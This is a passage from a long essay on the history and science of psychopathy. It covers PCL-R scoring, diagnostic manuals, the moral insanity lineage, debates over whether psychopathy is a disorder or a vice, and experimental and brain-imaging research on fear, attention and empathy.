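As Heilskov points out, the checklist also has no item for Cleckley's "specific loss of insight", the blindness to meaning that he thought explained the other traits. It includes items that his list lacked, such as juvenile delinquency, which describe a record of trouble. This is understandable in a test that Hare developed among prisoners, because a rater can check a criminal record more easily than whether a man grasps the meaning of shame. Cleckley's patients mostly ruined their own lives, whereas popular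 books portray the psychopath as a ruthless success, and Hare himself wrote of "social predators".

### Agreement between raters

In research, trained raters who score the same person independently usually agree closely on the total score. They agree more on items they can check against records, such as juvenile delinquency, than on items they have to judge from their impression of the person, such as shallow emotion.

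Experts can agree much less in court. The psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues studied Texas hearings on whether to keep sex offenders under state control after their sentences. Opposing experts had often scored the same man, and their totals differed by more than ordinary measurement error would explain. The state's expert usually gave the higher score.

This could happen because lawyers choose experts who already tend to score high or low. To test whether the side itself affects scores, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders from the same case files, and randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. On average, those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher PCL-R scores. Lawyers' choice of experts could not explain this difference, because the sides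 were assigned at random. The experts may still have been sincere, since small differences in judgement add up: scoring three items 2 instead of 1 raises a total from 27 to 30.

Forbes Winslow was confident that he could judge a prisoner by sitting through the trial. The PCL-R is still an improvement on this, because a second rater can go through the same 20 items and show where the first one went wrong. This helps the courts only if someone compares the two raters' scores on each item.

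### Antisocial personality disorder and the newer manuals

Psychopathy has never become a standard diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM. Since 1980 the manual has instead listed antisocial personality disorder, which is easier to diagnose consistently because most of its criteria describe conduct. In DSM-5, published in 2013, the diagnosis requires a pattern of violating other people's rights since age 15, shown by at least three of seven criteria: lawbreaking, deceit, impulsivity, aggression, recklessness, irresponsibility and lack of remorse. The person must also be an adult and have shown signs of conduct disorder, a childhood pattern of serious rule-breaking, before age 15.

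A man can be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder for lawbreaking, recklessness and irresponsibility even if he feels intense guilt about all of it. This is one reason the diagnosis is much broader than psychopathy. The New Republic reports that Hare classed about 20 percent of the male prisoners he tested as psychopaths, while surveys have usually found antisocial personality disorder in a much larger share of prisoners.

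The broader category does not include everyone in the narrower one, though. Dean and Colin have the same total on the PCL-R, but only Dean has antisocial personality disorder, because Colin was a well-behaved boy.

DSM-5 also contains an alternative model of personality disorders, in a section for proposals that need further study. In this model, antisocial personality disorder requires problems in how a person sees himself and relates to others, plus six of seven traits: manipulativeness, callousness, deceitfulness, hostility, risk taking, impulsivity and irresponsibility. It does not require conduct disorder in childhood. Colin clearly has five of the traits, and his diagnosis would depend on whether his boredom and affairs amount to impulsivity. Dean has a different five, and his diagnosis would depend on whether he lies enough to count as deceitful. Switching to this model could therefore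 give Colin the diagnosis and remove it from Dean.

The model adds an optional label, "with psychopathic features", for people who have little anxiety, do not withdraw from others and seek attention. This brings back some of the charm and calm in Cleckley's portrait. Heilskov thinks it may officially bring psychopathy back after almost half a century outside the manuals.

The World Health Organization went further in ICD-11, the current edition of its classification of diseases, and dropped nearly all the separate types of personality disorder. A doctor now decides whether a person has a personality disorder, rates its severity and may note which traits stand out. One of these is dissociality, a disregard for the rights and feelings of others that includes self-centredness and a lack of empathy. Another is disinhibition, a tendency to act rashly on the feelings of the moment. A doctor would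 probably record dissociality for Colin and both traits for Dean. Prichard and Kraepelin had not distinguished a lack of concern from a lack of self-control, but doctors using ICD-11 can record them separately.

### Did Prichard describe psychopaths?

Textbooks often trace psychopathy back through Prichard to Pinel or Rush. In *Psychopathy and Sociopathy*, Dinwiddie (2015) writes that a syndrome marked by the apparent absence of conscience has interested and frustrated clinicians "for centuries". Sackris places Rush, Pinel, Cleckley and present-day researchers in one tradition because all of them have tried to explain how a person can function fairly normally except in morality.

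In *A Note on Moral Insanity and Psychopathic Disorders*, the Australian psychiatrist Whitlock denies that the patients were alike. Whitlock went back to the original cases and suspected that few people who repeat the lineage had done so. Pinel gave three examples of mania without delusion. The first patient had been violent and impulsive since childhood, and Whitlock agrees that a modern doctor would probably call him a psychopath. The second was a man of good character who felt his attacks coming on and warned people to keep away. Whitlock thinks he had epilepsy. The third seemed so rational that a mob freed him, but he then got caught up in the excitement and attacked people with a sword. Whitlock considers this a clear case of mania.

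He found even less resemblance in Prichard's cases. He diagnosed mania, manic depression, epilepsy, obsessional neurosis, possible schizophrenia and, in a man of 46, early dementia. One patient had assaulted the clergyman of his parish but recovered completely. Diagnosing people from a few paragraphs written in the 1830s is risky, and another psychiatrist might reach different conclusions. But the argument does not depend much on the diagnoses, because Prichard himself described what these people had been like before they fell ill.

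Those descriptions are favourable. One man had been "remarkable for the warmth of his affections", and another was "of sober and domestic habits". None of the patients had a lifelong history of antisocial behaviour. The onset therefore differs from that in the modern diagnoses. The PCL-R has two items about trouble in childhood and youth, and DSM-5 requires such trouble for a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder. The outcome differs too, since Prichard's patients often recovered, while psychopathy is supposed to be a lasting part of someone's personality.

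Their moods also differed. Cleckley's patients were calm and hardly ever made a real attempt at suicide, whereas many of Prichard's were deeply depressed. Those who grieved over their neglected duties seem to have been capable of remorse, while a lack of remorse was one of Cleckley's criteria and is an item on the PCL-R. Prichard's "perfect selfishness" sounds like a trait on Hare's list, but Prichard's category also included recklessly generous people.

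Crime also separates the categories, though less clearly. Whitlock found criminal and aggressive behaviour "conspicuously absent" before the patients fell ill, and even during their illnesses the usual trouble was debt and embarrassment. Most of Cleckley's psychopaths were not serious criminals either, but they stole, brawled and lied throughout their adult lives.

The best evidence for the traditional lineage is a passage in Prichard's later book on insanity and the law, where he suggested that many people who had been reckless and depraved all their lives were perhaps really cases of moral madness. Whitlock himself quotes the passage but points out how tentative it is, since Prichard added that he mentioned the idea merely for completeness and hardly expected any practical result. Still, Prichard had seen that his category might extend to such people.

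Others extended Prichard's diagnosis of moral insanity to people he might not have included. In 1885 the *Journal of Mental Science* published the case of W.B., an educated, quiet man who liked reading newspapers and had enjoyed slicing up horses and people since boyhood. His doctor called him morally insane. The test Prichard found most reliable was whether a person's character had changed for the worse, and W.B.'s had not.

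By then psychiatrists also had a name that suited W.B. better. In 1863 David Skae had included "moral idiocy or imbecility" in his classification of mental diseases and described it as inborn moral perversion with instinctive cruelty and theft. A royal commission that sat from 1904 to 1908 heard evidence about both moral insanity and moral imbecility. Two doctors told it that a morally insane person takes up vice or crime suddenly "after many years of reputable life", while another described the moral imbecile as incorrigible from an early age. The commission recommended including only moral imbecility in the new law. Whitlock concludes that moral imbecility was a closer forerunner of the modern antisocial psychopath than moral insanity was, and he seems to be right.

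So modern psychopaths are mostly not the kind of people Prichard described, although later writers took the name and the puzzle from him and applied them to different patients. When a good husband suddenly becomes cruel at 50, his doctor should therefore look for dementia or mania. It would be a serious mistake to diagnose psychopathy because textbooks say that Prichard discovered it.

### Whether crime belongs in the definition

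Psychiatrists and philosophers still disagree about whether psychopathy is a medical condition or a moral judgement in medical language. Part of the dispute is about whether crime belongs in the definition. The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued in 2010 that their colleagues had come to treat a score on the PCL-R as if it were psychopathy itself. In their view, criminal behaviour may result from psychopathic traits but is not one of them. If crime is part of the definition, researchers can't properly ask whether psychopathy causes crime, and they will overlook callous people who stay within the law or never get caught.

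This is a narrower version of Wootton's complaint about circular explanations, and it also affects predictions. The New Republic reports Hare's finding that psychopaths were twice as likely as other prisoners to commit another crime after release. But the PCL-R gives points for juvenile delinquency, having a release revoked and committing many types of crime, and people who have often broken the law tend to break it again whatever their personality. To show that callousness improves the prediction, a researcher has to compare callous prisoners with less callous prisoners who have equally long records.

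Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann replied that the checklist measures antisocial tendencies in a broad sense and that nobody needs a conviction to score high. They are partly right, because a man who scored zero on all five antisocial items could still just reach 30. They also argued that a tendency to violate other people's rights from an early age is part of the condition, since personality shows in what people do. This argument is reasonable for the items on temper and childhood behaviour. The item on revoked release is harder to defend, because whether a man gets that point depends partly on how strict his parole officer was.

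Skeem and Cooke's argument leaves open whether psychopathy is a medical condition. Even without the items about crime, the rater would still be scoring callousness, lying, manipulation and lack of remorse, which are all moral faults.

### Disorder, vice or strategy

In 2006, the Canadian philosopher Louis Charland concluded from this that antisocial personality disorder and several related diagnoses are moral conditions, not medical ones. One reason he gave is that nobody can state the criteria without using moral terms. Another is that nobody could recover without becoming a morally better person. For example, no doctor would call Colin cured if he still cheated his relatives and felt fine about it.

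The argument from the criteria is weak, because a condition we describe in moral terms can still be a disease. Some people with dementia of the frontal lobes begin to steal and neglect their families. We describe these changes in moral terms too, but a brain scan can show that these people have a disease. Charland could answer that the scan makes the condition medical, and that psychopathy has nothing comparable. Whether psychopathy is a medical condition would then depend partly on whether anyone finds a defect.

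His argument from recovery is harder to answer. Many medical treatments, such as physiotherapy, need the patient's effort. But a man with a broken leg does his exercises in order to walk, and his doctors aren't trying to repair his willingness to do them. For Colin, a sincere wish to treat people better would be most of the cure. Still, a drug might one day make callous people care about others without any effort on their part, and that would surely be a medical treatment even though the improvement was moral.

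The best-known definition of disorder comes from Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatry, who proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the person must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must be harmful by the standards of the person's society. A heart that pumps badly meets both conditions. Illiteracy is harmful but does not count, because evolution did not equip anyone to read. On this definition, values help determine what is harmful, but whether anything has gone wrong is a biological question.

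Psychopathy would qualify if humans evolved to feel distress at other people's distress and this mechanism fails in psychopaths. It is less clear who suffers the harm. Max harmed himself, and Cleckley's patients generally fit the definition well. A swindler who dies rich and contented has harmed many people, but not obviously himself. If harm to others is enough, the diagnosis again depends largely on society's disapproval, although doctors still can't diagnose someone merely because they disapprove of him, since the definition also requires a dysfunction.

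Psychopathy may not involve any dysfunction. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some people are psychopathic because psychopathy benefited their ancestors. In a population where nearly everyone cooperates and trusts others, a few cheats can do very well. As they multiply, people grow suspicious and cheating becomes less successful, so the cheats remain a small minority. On this account, a lack of guilt is useful to a cheat, and psychopathy would not be a disorder on Wakefield's definition, however much harm it did.

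The theory fits Colin better than Max or Dean. Colin lives comfortably at other people's expense for years at a time, while Max gave up everything he had gained from the hospital for a bar fight. A defender of the theory could answer that the strategy needed to succeed only on average, and in the small communities of our ancestors, not in modern Georgia. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since we can't find out how many children prehistoric psychopaths had. The rarity of psychopathy doesn't help test the theory either. The New Republic puts its prevalence in the United States at a bit less than 1 percent, which suits a strategy that works only while it is rare, but it adds that schizophrenia is about as common, and few people think of schizophrenia as a strategy.

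Colin and Dean may need different explanations, a strategy for one man and a dysfunction for the other. Some critics, such as the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, doubt that there is a single condition to explain.

### Sadler's proposal

In *Vice and Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Aftab interviews the psychiatrist John Sadler about his 2024 book of the same name. Sadler wanted to know why some mental disorders involve wrongful or criminal conduct, which he calls vice, while most do not. He was at first inclined to remove such diagnoses from the diagnostic manual, because they seemed to turn doctors into police. About two decades of work changed his mind. He found that people had treated madness and sin as mixed for most of Western history, and that the sharp division between the mad and the bad was fairly recent.

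He now thinks that moral conduct is a mental function that, like thought or emotion, can be disordered. Doctors already separate ordinary worry from an anxiety disorder, and he wants them to use the same kind of criteria to separate ordinary vice from disordered vice. In his example, a starving man who steals a sandwich is not ill, but a person with kleptomania, who feels a recurrent urge to steal things he does not need, has a disorder.

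This partly answers Charland, because a condition can be both moral and medical. It also avoids treating every criminal as a patient, since Sadler says that much vice is not disordered. The history of the subject still gives some reason for caution. Cleckley observed his patients closely, but he also wrote a book arguing that homosexuality was a mental disorder, and promiscuity still earns two points on the PCL-R. Doctors have not always distinguished a fault in the patient from a preference of their own. Sadler partly shares this worry and fears that the potential for psychiatric abuse is growing.

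His proposal depends on the criteria for disordered vice. When Aftab asks whether ordinary vice might serve an evolutionary function, Sadler declines to rely on evolutionary psychology, so he probably does not want Wakefield's definition. Kleptomania is easy to classify as disordered because the thief often does not want what he steals and may hate stealing. Colin is a harder case because he wants the money, knows how to get it and has never minded taking it.

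## Since 1957: the search for a cause in learning, attention, emotion and the brain

Prichard, Cleckley and Hare all believed the people they described had sound intellects. If they were wrong, much of the puzzle would disappear. If a man can't make a plan or learn from a mistake, we don't need an unusual lack of feeling to explain why he keeps going back to prison.

Intelligence tests mostly support their assumption. *The interplay of attention and emotion* (Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, 2013) studied 24 psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin with an average IQ of about 100, and 25 other prisoners with an average of about 102. The study left out anyone who scored below 70, which could hide a difference. But when Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled many samples in 2019, they found only a very weak tendency for people with higher psychopathy scores to be less intelligent. This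 suggests that the brilliant psychopaths in films are unrepresentative, like the bloodthirsty ones.

In 1987 the psychologist Joseph Newman and two colleagues used a computerised card game to test something an IQ test doesn't measure, whether psychopathic prisoners would abandon a plan that had stopped working. Nine of the first ten cards won a little money, eight of the next ten did, and so on until every card lost. A player who stopped after about fifty cards would come out ahead. The psychopathic prisoners tended to play on and lose their winnings. In another version, where players saw a running record of their results and had to wait five seconds before taking the next card, they stopped about as early as everyone else. They could evidently recognise a losing game when they were made to pause and look at their results.

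Prisoners are a poor sample for judging capability, though, since the most capable psychopaths may never get caught. In 2001 Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues recruited people through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and asked them in confidence about their crimes. Thirteen scored high on psychopathy but had no convictions, and they did better on a test of flexible thinking than either convicted psychopaths or ordinary volunteers. Their hearts also sped up more when they had to give a speech about their own faults, whereas those of the convicted psychopaths sped up less than normal. The sample was very small, and having no convictions is only a modest kind of success, but the result raises the possibility that some of the defects researchers find in prisoners are specific to psychopaths who get caught.

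In 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare studied 203 managers whom their companies had picked for development programmes. The more psychopathic managers got good ratings for communication and strategic thinking but poor ones for teamwork, managing people and overall accomplishments. *The risks of unconcern* (2024) points out that psychopathic traits also occur in law-abiding people. So "otherwise capable" is roughly right about intelligence, but many psychopathic people manage their own affairs badly. A good theory of psychopathy should explain that as well as the callousness.

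### Low fear

In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken proposed that psychopaths feel unusually little fear. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) describes one of his experiments, in which a buzzer signalled that an electric shock was coming. Most people soon begin to sweat when they hear the buzzer, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so a researcher can measure their fear without asking about it. The psychopathic subjects' skin reacted less.

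Lykken also built a kind of maze out of levers. At each of 20 steps, the subject chose among four levers. One was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave a shock. Subjects were told only to learn the correct sequence, and the psychopathic subjects learned it about as well as the others did. But ordinary subjects also learned, without being told to, to make their mistakes on the levers that gave no shock, and the psychopathic subjects did this much less.

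Lykken argued that low fear leads to psychopathy by disrupting how children learn from punishment. When parents punish a boy for hitting his sister, the thought of hitting her eventually frightens him. A boy who feels little fear doesn't learn this, so his parents' usual methods fail and he grows up without a conscience. This would explain why prison did so little to deter people like Dean. It explains callousness less well. A child who leaves his sister alone only because he fears a slap has learned prudence, and he might happily hit her once his parents were out. Lykken also thought that a fearless child with skilful parents could grow up to be a hero, so even on his theory low fear isn't enough to make someone a psychopath.

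The effect is also less general than it first seemed. In 1970 Frank Schmauk tried different penalties in a similar task, and psychopathic subjects avoided the punished errors normally when each error cost them money. Perhaps they could learn from punishment as long as they cared about it.

Later work on conditioned fear gives mixed evidence. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (2013) reports that highly psychopathic offenders showed no bodily sign of learning to fear a face that signalled something unpleasant. Men with higher psychopathy scores had weaker reactions, and the affective items on the checklist were most strongly linked to this weakness. The men with the weakest bodily reactions still rated the warning faces as more unpleasant than the safe ones, and the researchers suspected that some were imitating a normal answer.

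*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016) divides psychopaths into a calm "primary" group and an anxious "secondary" group. The primary group learned to fear the signal normally, but the secondary group did not. This is a problem for Lykken's low-fear theory, which was meant to explain the primary group. In both groups, the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to detect threats, also responded more strongly than in other people. The low-fear theory predicts a weaker response.

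A defect found in adult prisoners might be a result of the lives they have led. Yu Gao, Raine and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by using records from Mauritius, where researchers had tested about 1,800 three-year-olds for how readily they learned to fear a tone that came before a loud noise. Twenty years later, 137 of the children had criminal convictions. As a group, they had shown no sign of fearing the tone at age three, while similar children without later convictions had. This is the kind of independent evidence needed to answer Wootton's objection, but it concerns crime in general, and most of the 137 were presumably not psychopaths.

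### Narrow attention

Newman thought that psychopaths feel fear normally but often fail to notice what ought to frighten them, because once they are pursuing something they take in little else. A cook with normal hearing may miss the doorbell while she is watching the milk, and on Newman's theory psychopaths are this absorbed much of the time.

He and David Kosson published a test of this in 1986. Prisoners saw numbers on a screen and had to learn by trial and error when to press a button. In one version, pressing for some numbers won money and pressing for others lost it. Psychopathic prisoners kept pressing for the losing numbers more often than the other prisoners did. In the other version, prisoners could only avoid losses, not win anything, and the difference disappeared. If psychopaths were simply bad at learning from punishment, they should have done worse in both versions.

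In 2010 Newman and colleagues tested fear in 125 prisoners. A sudden noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are expecting a shock, so the strength of the blink measures fear. The prisoners saw coloured letters, and the colour told them whether a shock might follow. When the task was to report the colour, psychopathic prisoners blinked as hard as the others. When the task was about something else, the threat strengthened their blinks much less than it did other prisoners'. The result was much the same when the researchers scored prisoners only on the half of the checklist that covers charm, lying and callousness, so the finding wasn't limited to impulsive men.

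*Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011), a follow-up with 87 prisoners, found that psychopathic men reacted weakly to a threat only if they were already concentrating on something else when it appeared. Larson and colleagues then repeated this design in a brain scanner. A red box meant that a shock might follow, a green box meant safety, and each trial also included a capital or small N. Psychopathic prisoners showed a weaker amygdala response only when the letter came first and they had to judge it. In that condition they also showed more activity in a part of the frontal lobes that helps people ignore distractions. When they had to report the colour of the box, their amygdala responded like everyone else's.

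These results are hard to reconcile with a general lack of fear. They also fit the card game, in which a five-second pause was enough to restore sensible play. But all of these experiments involved Newman or his close collaborators, so it would be good to have independent researchers replicate them.

Narrow attention could explain why the petrol-station robber gave no thought to prison, and perhaps why he gave none to the attendant's injuries, if he was thinking only about beer. It is less clear whether it could make anyone callous, because Hare's sailboat swindler focused on his victims for an hour and still took their deposit.

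### Other people's distress

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation for psychopaths' callousness, together with a much-cited test of whether they can tell moral rules from conventions. He started from the observation that some animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission, such as by baring its throat. He suggested that humans have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which sad or frightened faces set off.

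In Blair's account, a boy who hits his sister sees her cry, and her crying makes him feel bad. After a few times, the mere thought of hitting her makes him feel bad, so he stops himself. Later he reacts the same way to other acts that hurt people. A boy who doesn't react to crying never learns to feel bad at the thought of hitting her, though he may still learn that hitting gets him sent to his room. Blair's theory differs from Lykken's in that the ordinary child learns from his sister's pain rather than from his own punishment.

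In 1997 Blair and three colleagues compared the skin conductance of 18 psychopathic men, all in custody for murder or manslaughter, with that of other incarcerated men. The men looked at pictures of crying faces, of threatening things such as a snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face, and of neutral things such as a book or a rolling pin. Sackris reports that the psychopathic men reacted less than the others to the crying faces but no differently to the threats or the neutral objects.

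This is a problem for both theories. If the men lacked fear, they should have reacted less to the shark, although a picture of a shark is less frightening than waiting for a real shock. If they were merely concentrating on something else, it is unclear why they noticed the shark but not the crying face, and the experiment gave them no other task. Newman's supporters could answer that a man looking at a face may be attending to the hair. That is possible, but a theory that can explain any weak reaction by saying the man's attention was elsewhere is difficult to refute.

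Blair measured sweating, which is a sign of arousal, and a man who sees somebody crying may be alarmed for himself without feeling any warmth towards the other person. The measure therefore may not capture the kind of concern morality needs. The defect also seems to be broader than Blair's theory predicts. In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of how well people recognise emotions in faces and voices, and found that people high in psychopathy do somewhat worse with positive emotions as well as with fear and sadness. Blair later widened his theory to include problems with decision-making, which may explain Dean's life better, though he still considered the weak response to suffering the core of the disorder.

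Even so, Blair's test was an advance on Maudsley, who had no test for moral feeling. It did not use the men's crimes as evidence, and the comparison with other prisoners makes it less likely that he had measured the effects of prison. But nobody asked the men to try, so the test did not show what they could do if they tried, as the test with coloured wools did.

### What happens when psychopaths try

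Shane and Groat (2018) point out in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* that in most experiments in this field, researchers simply show people pictures and record their reactions. Such an experiment can show that psychopaths do not react normally, but not that they are unable to.

Harma Meffert and colleagues had taken up this question in 2013. The Dutch authorities brought 18 psychopathic offenders under guard to a scanner in Groningen, where the researchers compared them with 26 other men. Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the procedure. The men first watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, as they would watch a film they liked. Then the researchers showed them the clips again and asked them to try to feel what one of the people was feeling.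 Finally, the researchers touched the men's own hands in similar ways to find out which parts of the brain were active when the men felt the touch themselves.

Some of the same regions are active in most people when they watch someone else get hurt. During the first viewing, the psychopathic men showed less of this shared activity. During the second, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert's team concluded that these men are less inclined to empathise but can when they have to. That would help to explain how the same person can be charming at some times and callous at others.

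Shane and Groat extended the test beyond empathy. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in New Mexico, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist, while showing them disturbing pictures for six seconds each. Sometimes they asked people just to watch, and sometimes to make their emotional reaction stronger or weaker. When just watching, the psychopathic group showed less activity than the others in most of the regions involved in emotion. When people tried to react more strongly, activity rose in all the groups, and the psychopathic group reported feeling more, too. The researchers hadn't told people how to do this, so the psychopathic group may have used quite different methods from the others. Normal people also react more when they try, so a psychopath who tries may only reach the level that other people feel without trying.

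A larger study found evidence against preserved empathy. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more, as they looked at pictures of painful injuries. The psychopathic prisoners' brains responded normally or nearly so when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but the response stayed low when they imagined it happening to somebody else. This looks like a lack of concern for others rather than a general absence of feeling, but in this study the low response persisted despite the instruction to imagine the other person's injury. Prisoners with higher scores have also done worse on a task in which they were explicitly asked to work out how another person felt.

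The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, since "try to feel what he feels" is a more demanding instruction than "imagine this happening to him". The evidence is also indirect in both cases. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) cautions that reading Meffert's result as preserved empathy is somewhat speculative, because the result is purely neural. Two people with similar brain activity may not feel the same thing, and a person can concentrate hard on someone else's pain without wishing them well.

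In a 2015 study, Decety and two colleagues used a faster method, recording the brain's electrical activity while people watched others in pain. In psychopaths, the early part of the response, which reflects noticing, was normal, but a later part, which reflects continued interest, was weak. So they seem to notice suffering and then lose interest in it. People have some control over this later response. An ordinary viewer can reduce it by thinking about something else during an upsetting news report.

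Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for the same gap between ability and habit in thinking. They note that most studies find psychopaths can work out another person's point of view when a task requires it. In their task, which *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes, an avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls. People take slightly longer to report how many dots they see when the avatar sees a different number, as if they automatically counted from its position too. The avatar slowed psychopathic prisoners less, but they performed much like the other participants when they had to report its view.

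But the delay may have little to do with other people's points of view. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018) found the same kind of interference with objects that have no point of view. A figure that faces left may draw attention to the left, as an arrow would. If so, the psychopathic prisoners were just ignoring a distraction, and the experiment supports Newman's theory of narrow attention better than the idea that they fail to consider what other people see.

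If psychopaths can respond to other people but seldom do, a causal explanation is still possible, but it has to explain why they habitually leave this ability unused. One would also want to know whether a man could have used it as easily at the petrol station as he did in a scanner, where a researcher had just asked him to.

### Injured brains

People whose conduct changed after a brain injury offer a different kind of evidence, because their doctors know what went wrong and when. Phineas Gage became rude and unreliable after an iron bar went through the front of his brain. Marazziti and colleagues credit Antonio Damasio and his co-workers with tests for modern patients like Gage, who change greatly in personality but score normally on the usual examinations.

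Damasio's best-known early patient was an American accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. Afterwards his intelligence was well above average, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, divorced twice, and could take hours to choose a restaurant. He solved social and moral problems well on paper. He still knew what a sensible and decent person would do, but this knowledge no longer guided him. Patients with similar damage also showed almost no skin response when they only looked at disturbing pictures, but responded when they had to describe what was in them. This resembles the difference between watching and trying in Meffert's study.

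In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults with damage to the same part of the brain from infancy. One was run over at 15 months, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well. From childhood they lied, stole and got into fights, and punishment made no difference. They showed little guilt and later neglected their own children. Unlike the accountant, they also failed the paper tests, reasoning about moral dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do.

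The difference suggests that people need this part of the brain to learn morality, but can keep what they have learned if that part is damaged later. That would support Blair's and Lykken's theories, which both say that a missing emotion in childhood prevents moral learning. But two patients are weak evidence. Their thefts and lies were also impulsive and easy to see through, unlike those of Hare's sailboat swindler, and most psychopaths have no such injury. The cases show that early brain damage can produce something like psychopathy in a person of normal intelligence, but not that psychopathy usually arises this way.

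Other patients make it harder to attribute psychopathy to the amygdala alone. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalas in a woman known as S.M., probably in late childhood. She feels almost no fear of snakes, haunted houses or men with knives. Researchers who have studied her for decades describe her as friendly, and she has been the victim of crime more often than she has committed it. Sackris mentions a man who lost his entire limbic system, the group of structures involved in emotion that includes the amygdala, and whose ideas about morality did not change. One explanation is that he had already learned them before his injury in adulthood, but this works less well for S.M.

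### Brain scans

Since the 1990s researchers have looked for a defect in the brains of psychopaths with no brain injury, and have found a great many. Sackris lists reports of abnormalities in the amygdala, several parts of the frontal lobes, the cingulate cortex, the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, and the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. He thinks it would be surprising if people with such widespread damage could pass as normal in everything except morality.

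Researchers have studied the amygdala most, but two meta-analyses of its activity in psychopathy disagree. In 2019 Timm Poeppl and colleagues found reduced activity. Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs then pooled 25 studies, including 16 that Poeppl's team had also used, and did not. According to Sackris, Deming and Koenigs failed to reproduce any of Poeppl's results. Since the two analyses used largely the same studies, such complete disagreement probably comes from their statistical methods. Deming later led a review of individual studies, most of which had found no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala.

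One reason for the confusion is that many of the samples were tiny. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026) includes two well-known scanning studies, one that compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other people and one that compared eight with eight. Suppose the average psychopath really differs from the average control by half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider moderate. A study with 18 people in each group would detect this difference only about three times in ten, and a study with ten in each group would detect it less often. Small studies that do find a difference are likely to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference in the sample would reach statistical significance. A scan also yields thousands of measurements, so some will usually differ between the groups by chance.

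Reviews can also leave out null results. In 2021 Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared scanning studies of brain structure in psychopaths with the reviews that summarise them. The original studies reported many comparisons that found no difference, but the reviews mentioned proportionally far fewer of these. A reader who knew only the reviews, such as a lawyer preparing for a murder trial, would think the evidence far more consistent than it is. The comparison could not include unpublished studies.

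Drug use is another problem. Sackris cites an analysis that found less grey matter in two frontal regions of psychopaths, but everyone with psychopathy in the studies it covered had a history of substance abuse, which can affect the same regions. In Shane and Groat's sample, all 15 people in the high-scoring group had such a history, but so did 91 percent of the low-scoring group, which makes their comparison fairer than most.

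*Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (2021) reports that psychopathic offenders reacted more strongly than other people to violent scenes, in several brain regions that other researchers had found underactive. The attention theory could explain such reversals, since a violent film holds anyone's attention while a small picture in the corner of a task may not. Larson and colleagues made a similar suggestion about earlier results on the amygdala. To test this explanation, researchers would have to say in advance which tasks should produce a weak response.

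If one man cares about strangers and another doesn't, their brains must differ somehow, just as Finnish speakers' brains differ from other people's. Even a reliable difference would show only where in the brain the indifference appears, not whether it came from an injury, an inherited trait or years of treating people badly.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher who had already doubted that psychopathy is a single condition, concluded in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) that the search had failed because there was nothing to find. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) summarises his argument. Larsen calls psychopathy a zombie idea, meaning that scientists and the public still believe in it although the evidence has refuted it. In his view, people with the diagnosis perform like anyone else in experiments on empathy, emotion and self-control.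 He also argues that the murderer Ted Bundy, whom many people regard as the perfect example of a psychopath, had delusions, drug problems, low self-esteem and social awkwardness, which made him very unlike Cleckley's charming and untroubled patients.

Larsen has good grounds for his view of the brain scans and for rejecting the popular picture of a man with no feelings at all. In several questionnaire studies, psychopaths reported as much concern for others as anyone else did, though they may be lying or may not know what they are missing. But his claim, quoted by Cooperman, that their performance in empathy experiments is "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls" is too strong. Meffert's subjects differed from the controls until they received an instruction, and Decety's still differed after receiving one. Cooperman also wonders whether the tests are too simple to detect a subtle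 difference, and how many real psychopaths are eager to take part and be candid.

Researchers who use the diagnosis read the same literature differently. Shane and Groat had called weakened emotional experience "perhaps the most widely reported finding" about psychopathy, while acknowledging studies that found nothing or the opposite. Researchers who use the diagnosis can also use the small size of the samples to argue against Larsen. If a typical study would miss a moderate difference most of the time, many null results are roughly what we should expect even if the difference is real. But small samples also make the positive results less trustworthy. Settling the question will take much larger studies whose predictions the researchers publish beforehand.

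Defenders can also accept that no sharp line separates psychopaths from other people. High blood pressure has no natural threshold either, and doctors still have good reason to measure it. But the comparison works only if the checklist measures one thing, as a blood-pressure cuff does. Colin and Dean have the same total score, and it would be surprising if the same defect explained both men.

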